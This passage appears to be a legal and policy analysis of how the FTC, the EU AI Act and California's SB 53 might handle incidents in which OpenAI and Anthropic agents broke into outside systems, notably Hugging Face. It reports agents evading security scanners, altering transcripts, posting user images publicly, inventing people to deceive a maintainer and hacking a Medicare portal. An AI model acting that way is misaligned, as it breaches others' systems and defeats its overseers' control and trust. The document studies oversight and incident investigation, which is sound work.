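The comparison is of limited use for the break-ins because most safety claims concern products, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without their products' safeguards, so a failed test doesn't make a claim about the product false. Hugging Face also wasn't relying on any promise from OpenAI about how OpenAI ran its tests.

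The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted to outside image-hosting sites make a better deception case. The links were unlisted, but some were still public when Axios reported the leak. The ChatGPT users who had uploaded the images had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Allowing training is different from agreeing to publication, so the wording of OpenAI's privacy policy could decide the case.

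The FTC can find a practice *unfair* even if the company made no promises about it. It has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided a test it didn't know about. Measuring a model's hacking ability has real benefits, but doing it without monitoring mostly saved computing power. Injury is harder to prove, because the FTC would have to show harm to the site's users or treat Hugging Face itself as a consumer, as it has sometimes done with small businesses.

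The FTC used a comparable theory against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole guests' payment card details. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that weak security could be an unfair practice even though other people committed the theft. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order to "keep agents under control" would have the same defect. The FTC would have to name precautions, such as monitoring every test in which a model can use tools.

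Even a successful case might cost a company little at first. The FTC usually gets an order for a first violation of Section 5, and it can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

### The investigation and the Rytr dissent

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, one day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord is voluntary, but Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce it, presumably because breaking a public promise can be deceptive. Officials told reporters that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

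On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

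Ferguson's earlier views limit what the FTC can comfortably do with these documents. In 2024 the agency settled a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people can't avoid, and that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people *could* use a general-purpose tool to deceive. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency had cancelled the Rytr order, saying the original case did not meet the requirements of Section 5.

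Unlike the Rytr case, the Hugging Face attack involved a real break-in, and OpenAI was running the agents itself. Ferguson's Rytr dissent is a much bigger obstacle when a customer's agent does the damage, as at PocketOS, because the model's developer can compare itself to Rytr. The dissent also makes it hard for his FTC to act on forecasts. A company could answer a case built on Amodei's botnet forecast by quoting Ferguson on the need for proven injury.

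Brinsa points out that the FTC's long-standing policy on unfairness covers a significant risk of concrete harm. This gives the agency some room to act before anyone gets hurt, but it would have to tie the risk to a particular practice. A dissent doesn't bind a court or a future chairman, but the agency itself decided to cancel the order, and that decision will be awkward to explain away.

The federal government has also begun to demand prompt reports. Curi writes that in early October President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced a mandate for companies across the industry to notify and remediate immediately when incidents occur. The group was responding to what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi mentions no statute behind the mandate, and without one a company that stayed silent might face little more than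 political pressure.

### Europe's rules and unreleased models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm, to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold meant to cover the most powerful models.

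Developers must report a serious incident to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so it had until 25 July.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, though the Commission and OpenAI were in contact about it. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious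 an incident must be before it must be reported.

A larger gap concerns unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The lawyer Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that this wording reflects an early assumption that regulators would deal with finished models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model.

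The exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the Claude models in Anthropic's break-ins that were already on the market. But if the Act applied only to Sol, the Commission would investigate a minor participant in the attack and not the main one.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that sources who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Commission might also rely on the Act's rule that testing "in real world conditions" isn't exempt. That argument looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as deliberately done outside a simulated environment, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside one.

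The same gap affects the duties that apply before release. Signatories to the Code must submit a safety report before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a developer that never releases a model never faces that deadline. Henna Virkkunen called testing before release "key to reducing risk" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, but in July the test itself was the danger.

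### The planned European investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month, the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers, by Huxiu's count. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026, Euronews) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

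Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It wanted to find out, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

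A fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. OpenAI could object that its July conduct came before the Commission had any power to fine it. The Commission would have a stronger case against anything that continued after 2 August, such as poor risk assessment or a failure to report.

The EU's AI Office also has too few staff for its powers. Companies must now answer its requests and, where necessary, give it access to their models, but only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen expects the EU's additional capacity for evaluating models to be operational by 2027.

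### California's injury requirement

California's SB 53 avoids Europe's problem with unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer ever sells it. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

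The difficulty is in the list of incidents. The table applies the law, as California enacted it, to the Hugging Face attack.

| What a developer must report | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident | Very doubtful, given the damage reported |
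| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
| A model's deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The last row is the most promising, because the exemption for deception tests probably doesn't cover ExploitGym. The agents' evasion of OpenAI's security checks is a better basis for a report than the altered transcripts, since a security scanner is clearly a control and a scorer may not be. California would still have to show that this behaviour materially raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help the state, but the company could reply that it was warning about future models.

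The other incidents fit SB 53 even less well. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented people to deceive a software maintainer, but the law covers only deception of the developer. The agent that hacked the Medicare portal deceived nobody at OpenAI, as far as the public record shows.

The law would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI told the public one day after making the link. The Medicare breach is a better argument for changing the law. OpenAI had documented that breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 29 days later. A 15-day rule without the injury requirement would have required OpenAI to report the breach to California by 27 August, though not necessarily to Australia.

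Dropping the injury requirement altogether could overload regulators with reports. Brinsa cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, most of which aren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies. If there were 30,000 incidents and an official needed two hours for each, reviewing them would take 60,000 hours. That is a year's work for about 33 people, which is most of the AI Office's safety staff. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets into somebody else's computer without permission, whether or not it hurts anyone.

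Another weakness of both California's deadline and the EU Code's is that they start only when the company learns of an incident. Unless companies also have a duty to monitor their systems, a careless company gets more time to report than a careful one. Anthropic, for example, had nothing to report about its models' break-ins until it searched its records in July.

### Who establishes the facts

Regulators and courts both need a reliable account of what happened. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) states that policymakers need factual information about what AI systems have done. For the Hugging Face attack, much of this information came from an investigation that OpenAI invited and whose limits it set.

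On 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI, METR, which Painter heads, had published its own proposal for how incidents should be investigated. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access those researchers would need, only part of which METR got.

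| What METR proposed | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | More than a thousand, covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interview staff | Staff answered questions, but OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
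| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

METR answered seven agreed questions, using free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. OpenAI redacted the report and also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to the comments. METR could publish the general terms and state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

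A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the same access as an air-accident investigator, required by law if necessary. The complaint about scope is the strongest part of this criticism, because METR could describe the agents' conduct in detail but couldn't examine why OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue. That question is central to the case that the operator failed.

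OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. METR stands by its conclusions, several of which embarrassed OpenAI, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company dictated them. But OpenAI could have refused any of these visits, and another company may refuse them.

METR's July proposal focuses on the agents' "motives" and how training produced them, and covers the operator mainly in terms of which safeguards were active. This is a gap, because someone who suspects that managers ignored warnings would also want the managers' messages and meeting notes.

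Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies before anything goes wrong, with the same access as employees. It argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is working towards becoming such an evaluator. METR has already tried a limited version. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses. A regulator could require that kind of test without waiting for an incident.

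### The air-accident comparison

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident. It can compel people to hand over evidence, and it decides for itself what to examine. Airlines and manufacturers help with the technical work because they know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers to take part and they don't write the conclusions.

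The board investigates the causes of accidents and leaves it to others to assign blame. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of such investigations, and American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits are meant to make people more willing to admit mistakes. Claimants can still use facts that the board's investigators collect, but they have to prove fault themselves.

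METR has no such protection, and the FTC wants its files. Zweifel-Keegan lists METR among the targets of the FTC's investigation, while Brinsa writes only that the agency plans to ask it for information. Either way, a company deciding whether to invite METR in must now assume that a regulator may read what METR finds. METR was worried about discouraging such invitations even before the FTC confirmed its investigation. A law could remove the problem by requiring companies to admit outside investigators, or reduce it by keeping investigators' conclusions out of court and having regulators gather their own evidence.

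AI companies would object that a board investigating AI incidents needs access to trade secrets, such as how they train their models. Aircraft makers have secrets too, but customers already have their aircraft, whereas an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing its developer owns. A board would therefore need strict security and staff who can interpret training records. It could find both that a developer lost control of a system and that it had failed to monitor that system, just as an air-accident report can find that a part failed and that the airline had skipped an inspection.

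An air-accident board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. It sends them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft type until the maker has fixed a fault. The European Commission has a similar power to restrict a model's access to the EU market, but the developer could still run the model internally. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for a broken promise or an unfair practice, but it has no general power to suspend a model's use.
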